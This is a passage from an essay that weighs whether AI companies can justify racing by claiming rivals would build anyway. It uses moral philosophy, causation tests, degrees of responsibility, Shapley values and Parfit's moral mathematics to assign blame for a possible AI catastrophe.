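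Bernard Williams described a similar chemist two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is an unemployed chemist with a doctorate, poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will not close if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

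A utilitarian, a consequentialist who ranks outcomes by total well-being, would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer and denied that it was obvious. In his view, each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for the zealous chemist's research as for his own, because he could have prevented it. George must then set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that the efficient thing to do, and Williams thought nobody could live like this and keep their integrity.

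Integrity gives George a reason to refuse the job, but it gives the head of an AI company less reason to stop. Amodei believes that building AI carefully is the right response to the danger, so he can continue without acting against his convictions. An employee who thinks that nobody should be doing the work faces a dilemma closer to George's.

MacAskill and Mogensen offer a case, Arms Trader, in which the agent's own convictions play no part. You can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians. If you refuse, the dictator will buy them from one of your less scrupulous competitors. They think you should refuse, and they explain this by the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. The civilians will suffer in either case, but if you refuse you will not have been an active party to it. (This assumes that you do harm even though the dictator decides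 to use the weapons, which some deontologists dispute.)

A consequentialist who accepts the facts as stated has to disagree, because refusing saves nobody. The dealer may make the sale, and ought to if he would give the profit to a hospital and his competitor would spend it on luxuries. Consequentialists can soften this conclusion by questioning the facts, since a refusal might delay the shipment, raise the price or shame the next dealer. They may well be right about real arms deals, but their objection to selling then depends on the dealer's choice making a difference.

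The argument is stronger when the replacement would do something worse. Suppose the competitor's weapons would kill 1,000 civilians, while this dealer's weapons, which often jam, would kill 900. A consequentialist now thinks he must sell. A deontologist compares 900 deaths that the dealer helps to cause with 1,000 that he fails to prevent. If each death he causes counts *w* times as much as one he fails to prevent, he should refuse if 900*w* is greater than 1,000, which means *w* is above about 1.11. Even someone who thinks killing is only slightly worse than letting die should therefore tell him to refuse. If his weapons would kill only 100 people, he should refuse only if *w* is above 10, and many moderate deontologists would let him sell. A deontologist can therefore accept "someone else would do something worse" as a justification, but only if the alternative would be much worse.

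In both stories, someone else decides how much work there is to do. The laboratory has one post to fill and the dictator has one order to place, so George and the dealer would each keep a rival out by accepting. An AI company that enters the race doesn't keep anyone out. OpenAI kept building AI systems after Anthropic was founded, and both companies' systems now exist.

George would also have worked slowly, which was the whole advantage of hiring him. An AI company cannot easily work slowly. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push the rest of the industry to adopt them. He admits a tension in this plan, because being ahead gives the company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field.

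### Three companies

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong when each company reasons that someone else would build advanced AI anyway. Three companies are building it, and the risk of catastrophe depends on how many continue. Some risk remains even if all three stop, because someone else might build it in secret.

| Companies building | Risk of catastrophe | Reduction if one more stops |
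|---|---|---|
| Three | 20% | 1 point |
| Two | 19% | 4 points |
| One | 15% | 13 points |
| None | 2% | – |

If all three companies are building, each can truthfully say that 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk would remain if it left, but its leaving would still remove one point. If the catastrophe is extinction, that point amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a consequentialist would ask what the company achieves by staying that outweighs them.

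A joint halt by the three companies removes 18 points. Each company's exit removes only 1 point if the other two carry on, so the separate exits add up to 3 points, and it is hard to say after a disaster who was responsible for the other 15. Before a disaster, it is more useful to know that each exit increases the benefit of the next. Once one company has left, a second exit removes 4 points instead of 1, and a third removes 13. If one company's exit has a 10 percent chance of leading both of the others to stop, and otherwise neither does, it removes 2.7 points in expectation instead of 1.

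Now suppose that the company considering leaving is the safest of the three. If it leaves alone, the other two relax their standards, and the risk rises from 20 to 22 percent. Anthropic's policy describes a situation of this kind. If the others follow, the risk still falls by 18 points. If *p* is the chance that they follow, leaving lowers the expected risk by 18*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above 10 percent. The company should therefore leave if it thinks *p* is above that threshold and stay if it thinks *p* is below it.

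The company could also keep building and promise to stop if the others do. If they refused, it would lose nothing by having made the promise. In the example, each percentage point the company can add to the probability of a joint halt lowers the risk by 0.18 percentage points, or about 14 million expected deaths. So a consequentialist who stays in the race because leaving alone would backfire also has a powerful reason to spend money and political influence on getting everybody to leave together. Amodei similarly distinguishes between what Anthropic will do alone, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and limits on the pace of progress, which he wants companies to adopt together. He notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

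He does not want a joint halt, though. His claim that stopping is "infeasible" relies on replaceability, but his claim that it is "undesirable" relies partly on the benefits of AI, which would be a reason to build even if every rival had given up. The two reasons need separate defences, because a company that would carry on building after all its rivals had stopped cannot use them as an excuse.

Supporters of Anthropic sometimes overstate what its presence in the race contributes. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the company, suggests that stopping alone is a bad bet for someone who thinks that things have an 80 percent chance of going right if they build AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Staying in the race would add 20 points only if it guaranteed winning. If the chance of finishing first is one in three, the overall chance of a good result is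 (1/3 × 80) + (2/3 × 60), or about 67 percent, so staying adds less than 7 points. The extra competition might also make the rivals hurry. If it cut their chance of getting things right from 60 to 50 percent, the overall chance would fall to 60 percent, the same as if the developer had stopped.

None of these probabilities is known, and the people best placed to estimate them have a stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei may be sincere, but a company in this position has a strong interest in concluding that its departure would make the world less safe, and it should discount its estimate accordingly.

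### Is the race as fixed as it looks?

A company that holds back will be replaced only if its rivals go on to build. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people assume too easily that rivals will. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that the world has developed slowly or left alone. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even in countries that have no agreement with each other about it. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939.

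Her list is good evidence that profitable technologies don't inevitably get built, but weaker evidence that AI companies would stop now. Human cloning never had tens of thousands of employees or hundreds of billions of dollars of investment behind it, and it is much easier to give up a technology before an industry depends on it.

Grace also questions whether the companies are in the kind of race they describe. She compares three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In the other two games, building by either player may destroy everything both players own. The table gives your expected payoff.

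| Who builds | Ordinary arms race | 50% chance of destruction | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the arms race, a player should build regardless of what the other player does. Building yields 9 rather than 0 if the other player holds off, and −1 rather than −10 if they build. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. If destruction is certain, a player should never build. If the chance of destruction is 50 percent, a player should build if the other player builds and hold off otherwise.

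On these payoffs the game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. That seems to support the companies' description, because many people who work on AI put the risk well below 45 percent. But the payoffs also treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival, since each counts as a loss of 10. Grace says her numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on this one. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8 percent, while building in response to another builder is still worthwhile up to 90 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, neither player would want to start the race, but each would want to join it if the other had started.

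Parties in a prisoner's dilemma will break an agreement to stop building whenever they think they can get away with it, so they need someone to punish violations. Players who want to build only if others build will keep an agreement as long as they trust each other to keep it, so inspections and shared evidence about the danger might be enough. Grace points out that some coordination needs no agreement. Nearly everyone refrains from eating sand, for example, because they know it would do them no good.

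*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but it doesn't follow that any of them would be wise to win.

Grace's point weakens the replaceability argument less than it may seem to. The argument needs only the prediction that rivals will build, and a rival whose reasons for building are mistaken is as dangerous as one whose reasons are good. But the prediction is less certain if rivals are mistaken, because a company may be able to persuade them that they have misjudged the danger, whereas it can't talk them out of a real incentive.

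The companies also help to make the prediction true. Semafor notes that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. Each company is one of the rivals the other has in mind. If every company carries on because it expects the others to, they will all be right, but that will not be evidence of what would have happened if one had stopped.

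China is harder to influence than another American company. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an international deal. If American companies stopped without one and Chinese developers carried on, the risk would be much higher than the 2 percent in the example. This is an objection to stopping for good, but it cannot justify refusing a delay shorter than the American lead, if all the American companies join it. With a lead of 6 months, they could spend up to 6 months on safety before anybody in China overtook them.

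A company that gives up the race can still do safety research. In one of Grace's models, your rival puts all its effort into capability and none into safety. You can match it and have an even chance of finishing first, or put everything into safety and be sure of losing. Half of your safety work carries over to the rival. With a 7 percent chance that unsafe AI causes doom, and some smaller dangers that are worse if the rival wins, the better choice in this model is to put everything into safety, because making the rival's system half as safe as it could be does more good than a chance to win with an unsafe one. Anthropic disputes a premise of this model, saying that developers who pause lose their ability to do safety research. If safety researchers need the newest models to learn anything useful, and only companies in the race have those models, leaving the race sets back safety research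 more than Grace's model assumes.

### What happens when one company holds back

Anthropic has since shown a little restraint itself. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Amodei had disclosed a delay in the company's next model. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

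The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one stage of training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. This does not prove that Anthropic is replaceable. The company continued its research during the delay, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen if it left the race. A sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training another model and would have had a gap anyway.

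A different kind of restraint seems to have more effect. Amodei has committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The wait repeats with each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. The delay is still limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

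The length of the pretraining delay is a poor measure of its value, because Amodei wanted the time for safety work. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a three-day delay to a technology that ended all death would mean about 510,000 more deaths. On a simple count of lives, the delay would save more than that if the extra work on security and alignment cut the risk of extinction by just over 0.006 percentage points.

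Whether rivals copy such restraint matters more than either figure, and the evidence is mixed. Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, though their response does not commit them to slowing down. Policies like Anthropic's have had more definite effects. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

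Amodei describes one way this happens. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

If rivals pay this much attention to Anthropic, they presumably notice its racing too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a poor trade-off if even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate. Its influence also undermines the excuse that rivals would do the same whatever it did. Anthropic can answer that copying a safety practice is easy and may help a rival to recruit, whereas copying an exit would mean giving up the business. That is a fair answer,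 but it shows only that rivals are less likely to copy an exit. If Anthropic claims to be shaping its industry, it still can't treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed when it decides whether to build.

### When other people are already breaking the rule

People in the AI safety debate often ask whether working with an AI company breaks a deontological bar. In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander tries to work out where such bars come from, starting with the rule against assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones. He argues that someone who plans an assassination for the greater good is probably wrong about its consequences. Even someone who is right should know that many more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, and that the only stable arrangement is for none of them to act on that belief.

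The traditional test is to universalise the rule, by acting as if everybody were going to follow it. This gives the right answer on assassination but the wrong one on disarmament. There would be no more war if every country abolished its army, but the result would be disastrous if Ukraine alone did so. In most moral decisions, as in Ukraine's, one party has to choose without controlling what the others do.

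Alexander therefore tries a weaker rule, that one should not be the first to break a norm that is generally working. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries already have armies. But people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has stopped working. Alexander does not think, for example, that the recent attempts to assassinate President Trump entitle Republicans to retaliate. The rule is also too permissive. There is clearly no working norm against mild misinformation online, yet Alexander still thinks it would be wrong to exaggerate a good charity's merits on his blog to attract donations.

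His best attempt combines the two ideas: you should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. Ukraine may keep its army, because its enemy would keep its own. Alexander must not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at him and doesn't guarantee that he will lose. He admits that the line is blurry. He thinks he would have to be honest even if he lost 10 percent of his subscribers as a result, but he can't say what percentage, if any, would change the answer.

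Applying this to AI, Alexander finds that the norm against supporting AI companies has thoroughly broken down. He also sees no group that is refraining from supporting the least responsible companies and would be betrayed by people who support the most responsible ones. He concludes that neither people who work with AI companies nor campaigners who use mass politics to try to stop them are currently violating a deontological bar.

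Alexander notices that his reasoning about AI companies would also justify becoming a concentration camp guard if you could get away with being 90 percent as brutal as the average guard, a case someone had raised on Twitter. He thinks that to refuse the job, you would have to act as if everyone were going to follow your rule even though you know they won't, and that the same principle would require Ukraine to disarm.

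Alexander may be conceding too much. His best version of the rule excuses people only when an enemy would exploit their restraint. Someone who turns down the guard's job is not at war with the other guards and loses nothing to them, so the exception doesn't cover him. The weaker rule about working norms would let him take the job, but Alexander had already found that rule too permissive about misinformation.

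Deontologists can explain why a person should refuse the guard's job without any test based on norms. A guard who is 90 percent as brutal as his replacement is like the dealer whose weapons kill 900 people instead of 1,000. If the harm a person does counts just over 1.11 times as much as the harm he prevents, both are forbidden. The same reasoning permits what Oskar Schindler did. He too took part in something terrible that would have gone on without him, but he used his factories, which supplied the German army, to save about 1,200 Jews who would otherwise have died, and he did not have to brutalise anyone to do it.

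An AI company that stops is more like Ukraine than the person who refuses the guard's job, because its rivals' systems could kill its own staff along with everyone else. But while an army can stop an invasion, it is much less clear that building a second dangerous AI protects anyone from the first. Amodei thinks it can, because he expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If he is right, a careful company may be able to invoke Ukraine's exception, provided its systems prevent more danger than they add. In the example of the three companies, the company whose exit raises the risk to 22 percent would meet this condition, but the one whose exit lowers it to 19 percent would not.

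## How can each builder be responsible when none of them made the difference?

The replaceability argument is about what a company should do next, but a company could make a similar excuse after a disaster by saying that its rivals would have caused the same harm without it. Suppose that three companies' AI systems attack on the same day and kill a billion people, and that any one of them would have killed the same people by itself. Each company can truthfully say that its system made no difference. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody is responsible for the deaths, but it is surprisingly hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong.

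### Two fires and one house

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test in British and American law, understandably, since we care whether people's actions change anything. The test fails in cases of *overdetermination*, where each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm alone. Suppose two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Since the house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, the but-for test implies that neither person burned it down, a conclusion courts uniformly reject.

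Describing the harm in more detail can let the test count each fire as a cause, but it also makes the test count too many other things. Two fires probably burn a house a little faster than one, so each fire may have been necessary for the house to burn exactly when and how it did. But almost anything can affect exactly how a house burns, so a neighbour who left a gate open and let in a draught would count as a cause too.

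The best-known alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without the act. In the house example, the first person's fire, the dry timber and the absence of firefighters were enough to burn the house down, even without the second person's fire. The timber and the absence of firefighters would not have been enough on their own, so the first person's fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second person's fire a cause. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept this test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it.

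On the NESS test, all three AI companies caused the billion deaths. Given the world's poor defences, each company's system was enough to cause them, and the poor defences alone would have killed nobody. The test gives the same result if no single system was enough but any two were, because each system is then a necessary part of a pair that was enough.

Courts are more lenient about omissions. If two people each fail in a legal duty to prevent a harm, and either failure alone would have let it happen, courts mostly hold neither liable. An AI company would therefore do better in court if it could describe its part in a disaster as failing to install a safeguard rather than releasing a dangerous system.

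### When one company gets there first

AI systems are unlikely to attack on the same day. One company's system would more likely cause the catastrophe before its rivals had finished theirs, which philosophers call *preemption*. In the legal version, one fire burns the house down shortly before another reaches it. The but-for test again implies that neither fire destroyed the house, but courts hold only the person who started the earlier fire liable. The NESS test is supposed to give the same result as the courts, because the later fire could burn the house down only if the house was still standing.

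Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, question whether the test can handle every case of preemption. One worry is that we leave the later fire out of the sufficient set because we already know it did not do the damage, so the test relies on the judgement it was meant to explain. In simple cases that judgement is at least clear. Franz caused his prisoner's death and Hans did not, although Hans would have killed the prisoner if Franz had stayed at home. Deontologists can therefore say what Franz did to his prisoner without mentioning Hans, which they could not do with the counterfactual account of harm.

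A company whose system kills a billion people in March has caused those deaths, even if a rival's system would have killed the same people in June. The rival has caused none of them, but it took the same gamble and differs only in being three months slower, which seems a poor reason to blame it less.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Both tests treat causation as all or nothing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure of how close an act came to making the difference. An agent's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent's act. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

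Their main example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, no other votes would need to change, and each of the six supporters would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

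For the three AI companies whose systems were each enough to cause the outcome, *k* is 2, because the other two systems would have to be absent before the outcome depended on the third. Each company's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/3. Suppose instead that one company's model could only design a deadly virus and another company's robots could only make it. Without either company there would have been no epidemic, so each company's degree of responsibility is 1.

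These numbers are not shares of a total, since the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6 and the two virus companies' degrees add up to 2. Chockler and Halpern also apply their measure to the reliability of computer systems. The system fails without a component whose degree is 1, but it can survive the loss of any two components if the degree is 1/3. On this reading, the three companies' low scores show that the catastrophe was hard to prevent, since all three would have had to stop. The scores don't mean that each company behaved only a third as badly as a lone builder would have.

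The measure depends on how many changes are needed but not on how big they are. Halpern gives an extreme example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). One voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. If the big voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, only one change is needed to make the single vote decisive, so the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the big voter had to cast them all the same way, the small voter could never have been decisive, so the degree is 0. A tiny AI company's degree of responsibility could similarly depend on whether we assume its giant rival could have cut back or could only have stopped altogether.

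Preemption raises the same difficulty. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if we can hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that is too far-fetched because Billy never misses, we have to imagine instead that he doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. So the formula does not settle how much a close rival reduces a company's responsibility until someone decides which alternatives are realistic.

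Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the average of the agent's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thought the live bullets were equally likely to be anyone's, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

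Suppose that an AI company about to release a system sees three possibilities:

- There is a 3 percent chance that its system will cause a catastrophe that no other system would have caused, which would give it a degree of responsibility of 1.
- There is a 6 percent chance that its system and two others will each be enough to cause one, which would give it a degree of 1/3.
- There is a 91 percent chance that its system will not cause a catastrophe, which would give it a degree of 0.

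The company's degree of blame is (0.03 × 1) + (0.06 × 1/3), or 0.05. A rival with the same beliefs that releases a similar system has the same degree of blame, whichever of them causes the catastrophe. This approach handles the case of the slower company better than either causal test does.

An agent's degree of blame depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation. Under the second, as under Lazar's standard for judging risks, an AI company gains nothing by skipping its safety tests.

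Even then, the measure covers only part of what we mean by blame. Chockler and Halpern say it leaves out the agent's intentions and alternatives. President Truman was certainly responsible to some degree for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge whether he acted wrongly, we also need to know what else he could have done.

### Dividing up the risk

A regulator who wanted AI companies to pay into a disaster fund would need shares that add up to the whole. The Shapley value provides them by averaging the risk each company adds over every order in which the companies could enter the industry. In the last section's example, three companies together raise the risk of catastrophe from 2 to 20 percent. The first to enter adds 13 percentage points, the second adds 4 and the third adds 1. Three companies can enter in six different orders, and each company takes each position in two of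 them. Its average contribution is therefore (13 + 13 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/6, or 6 points, and the three shares add up to the full 18-point increase.

If the regulator instead charged each company only for the 1 point that its own exit would remove, nobody would pay for the other 15.

The Shapley value can also be positive for a company that makes the world safer by staying. Suppose one of the three companies is more careful than the others and its presence restrains them, as in the earlier example where its exit raised the risk from 20 to 22 percent. The other figures below are invented.

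| Companies building | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The careful company alone | 8% |
| One careless company alone | 15% |
| The careful company and one careless company | 17% |
| Both careless companies | 22% |
| All three | 20% |

The careful company adds 6 points to the risk if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, and it removes 2 if it enters last. Its Shapley value is 2 points, and each careless company's is 8. So the careful company would have to pay into the fund even though the risk would be higher without it. It might complain that nobody should charge it for the danger it would pose if it had no competitors. That complaint is reasonable only if it would not build without them. A company that would build dangerous AI for the sake of the benefits, with or without rivals, has a weaker case for a refund.

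### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

A person's share of what a group achieves is a bad guide to how that person should act. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists relying on such shares as the first of five mistakes in moral mathematics. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform would provide enough weight to lift them out, and four others are already on their way. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If you join, your share of the rescue is a fifth of the hundred lives, or twenty, so counting shares favors joining. But the miners will be saved without your help, so joining would save no one and leave the other ten to die.

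The mistake can also lead you to leave a rescue that needs you. In a second case, saving a hundred people takes four rescuers, and only four are available, including you. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is now 25 lives, which is less than fifty, but if you leave, the hundred die. Parfit concludes that you should do whatever leads to the most lives being saved. For the same reason, a company in the original three-company example shouldn't treat its Shapley value of 6 points as the good it would do if it were the only one to leave.

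The second mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but both clearly acted wrongly. To explain this, he claims that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He thinks both consequentialists and their opponents should accept this.

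Parfit defines the group that did the harm as the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. Requiring the smallest group excludes people who played no part. Parfit would also have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Fred Astaire one of his killers. For the three AI systems that were each enough to kill a billion people, the smallest group is all three companies. On this account, each company acted wrongly, and it is no defence that the other two would have been enough.

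A company that builds only because its rivals do might argue that it does not belong to the responsible group. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that causes a painful death. Y knows this, and kills the victim painlessly as a side effect of saving another person's life. Parfit says that X alone harmed the victim, because Y would not have acted if X had not used the poison. He adds that it is morally irrelevant that Y did the killing, which many deontologists would deny. The company could say that it is like Y, because it would not have built anything if its rivals had never started. On this argument, the smallest group that could have prevented the catastrophe consists only of the rivals.

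This defence works only for a company that was reacting to rivals who were not reacting to it. If two companies each build only because the other does, either could have prevented the catastrophe by holding back, since the other would then have held back too. Both are therefore responsible under the but-for test. If they are instead in a true prisoner's dilemma, each would have built regardless of what the other did. Neither could have prevented the catastrophe alone, but both belong to Parfit's group.

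The last three mistakes Parfit describes are ignoring small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person may not be worth worrying about, but a nuclear engineer who ignored a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people would be badly wrong. To show that imperceptible effects matter, Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. After all the torturers have pressed their buttons, the victims are in agony.

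### Can a small chance of making a difference be enough?

Consequentialists may be uneasy about Parfit's appeal to groups. If an act's rightness depends on its consequences, it is hard to see why belonging to a harmful group should matter when your own act changed nothing. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) points out that even if a group has a duty to act differently, "I am not the group". He also rejects assigning each person an equal share of the harm, which he regards as creative bookkeeping.

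Kagan thinks consequentialists need neither device, because individual acts do make a difference in expectation. If a supermarket orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 leads to the raising and killing of 25 chickens. A customer who has no idea how many others have bought one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which is one death in expectation.

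The same reasoning applies to AI developers if there is a threshold. Suppose inspectors can monitor ten developers, but an eleventh would overwhelm them and raise the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. A new developer that thinks it has a 5 percent chance of being the eleventh adds 1 percentage point of risk in expectation, even if it turns out to be the seventh.

The expected effect is much smaller for someone who knows the threshold is far away. If the supermarket always throws out a lot of unsold chicken, one more sale may be very unlikely to affect its next order. The effect can also vanish once the threshold has been passed by a wide margin. An AI company that knew for certain that two rivals' systems would each cause the same catastrophe would add no expected harm by building a third. The philosopher Richard Chappell accepts such results in *When is inefficacy objectionable*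 (2020). If everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever you do, he thinks cooperating is pointless and the fault lies with the others, not with consequentialism. In his view, the theory would have a problem only if people who all successfully followed it together caused a disaster.

That could happen with AI companies. Suppose a single builder raises the risk from 2 to 20 percent and further builders add nothing. If three companies are already building, each can correctly calculate that it would not lower the risk by leaving on its own, so a small benefit is enough to justify staying. All three stay, and together they raise the risk by 18 points. In *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022), Chappell argues that the case for individual impact is clearer when put in terms of probability. If three steps raise the risk by 18 points in total, at least one of them must raise it. But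 here the first builder to enter causes the whole increase, and none of the companies is now deciding whether to be the first.

Parfit gives consequentialists a partial answer. He says that someone who does the best they can individually may still fail to do what they ought. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade it to do so. A company that never tried to arrange a joint halt therefore can't defend itself just by proving that stopping alone would have been useless.

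Kagan discusses cases that seem to have no threshold. In one, thousands of factories scatter their pollution so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any factory, although the combined pollution makes people ill. He argues that at some point one more molecule must make a difference. Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that he had not shown this. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing all the grains does. In the same way, a long series of increases might cause severe pain without any single increase making the pain worse. If so, there is no threshold, and a supposed one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing one gives nobody a reason to refrain.

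Chappell argued in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that cases in which many people together cause harm but no one makes a difference are always misdescribed. Either many contributions each make a tiny difference or a few of them trigger a big one, and the expected harm is much the same either way. Parfit is inclined to agree that a pain can get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. People make small mistakes about their own experiences, so it would be odd if they could never overlook a slight increase in pain.

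Nefsky's objection does little to help the leading AI companies if the danger is extinction. There are few of them, their contributions are large, and extinction is not vague in the way that a heap of sand is. The objection is more relevant to gradual harms. If people slowly lost control of their institutions because a hundred thousand businesses each let AI make a few more decisions, it might be impossible to find a business whose decisions made things noticeably worse.

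### Do more builders mean less responsibility each?

Several companies can each be fully responsible for the same harm, so a company's responsibility need not shrink when there are more companies. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an example in *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*. He wins a debate because two of the three judges vote for him. He would have lost if either of them had voted the other way, or if he had not taken part, so all three people are fully responsible for the victory in the but-for sense. This is consistent because each person's contribution depended on the others'.

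Blame also doesn't shrink when more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same victim, we convict each of murder. If sharing did reduce blame, an AI company would have a reason to publish its methods and help others build the same dangerous system, which would lower its own blame while making the world more dangerous.

The number of builders can still affect blame indirectly, by changing what each could have achieved. In the three-company example, a sole builder could cut the risk far more by stopping than one of three could, so a sole builder who carries on ignores a much stronger reason to stop. But the small effect of stopping alone does not excuse a company in a crowded industry for failing to support a joint halt.

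Someone who loses a house should be compensated for one house, however many people burned it down. When several people's acts combine to cause a harm, British and American courts ordinarily make each of them liable for the full amount, but the victim can collect it only once.

### How people divide blame

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow any of these rules. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) asked 69 people to play a game in teams with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, the participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw everyone's answers, learned whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

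Gerstenberg and Lagnado divided participants into three groups, each with a different rule for winning. In the first group, the team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6. In the second, it lost if any player's answer was wrong by more than 2. In the third, it won if at least one player got the exact answer. The second rule is the closest to the case of an AI catastrophe, which one dangerous system may be enough to cause.

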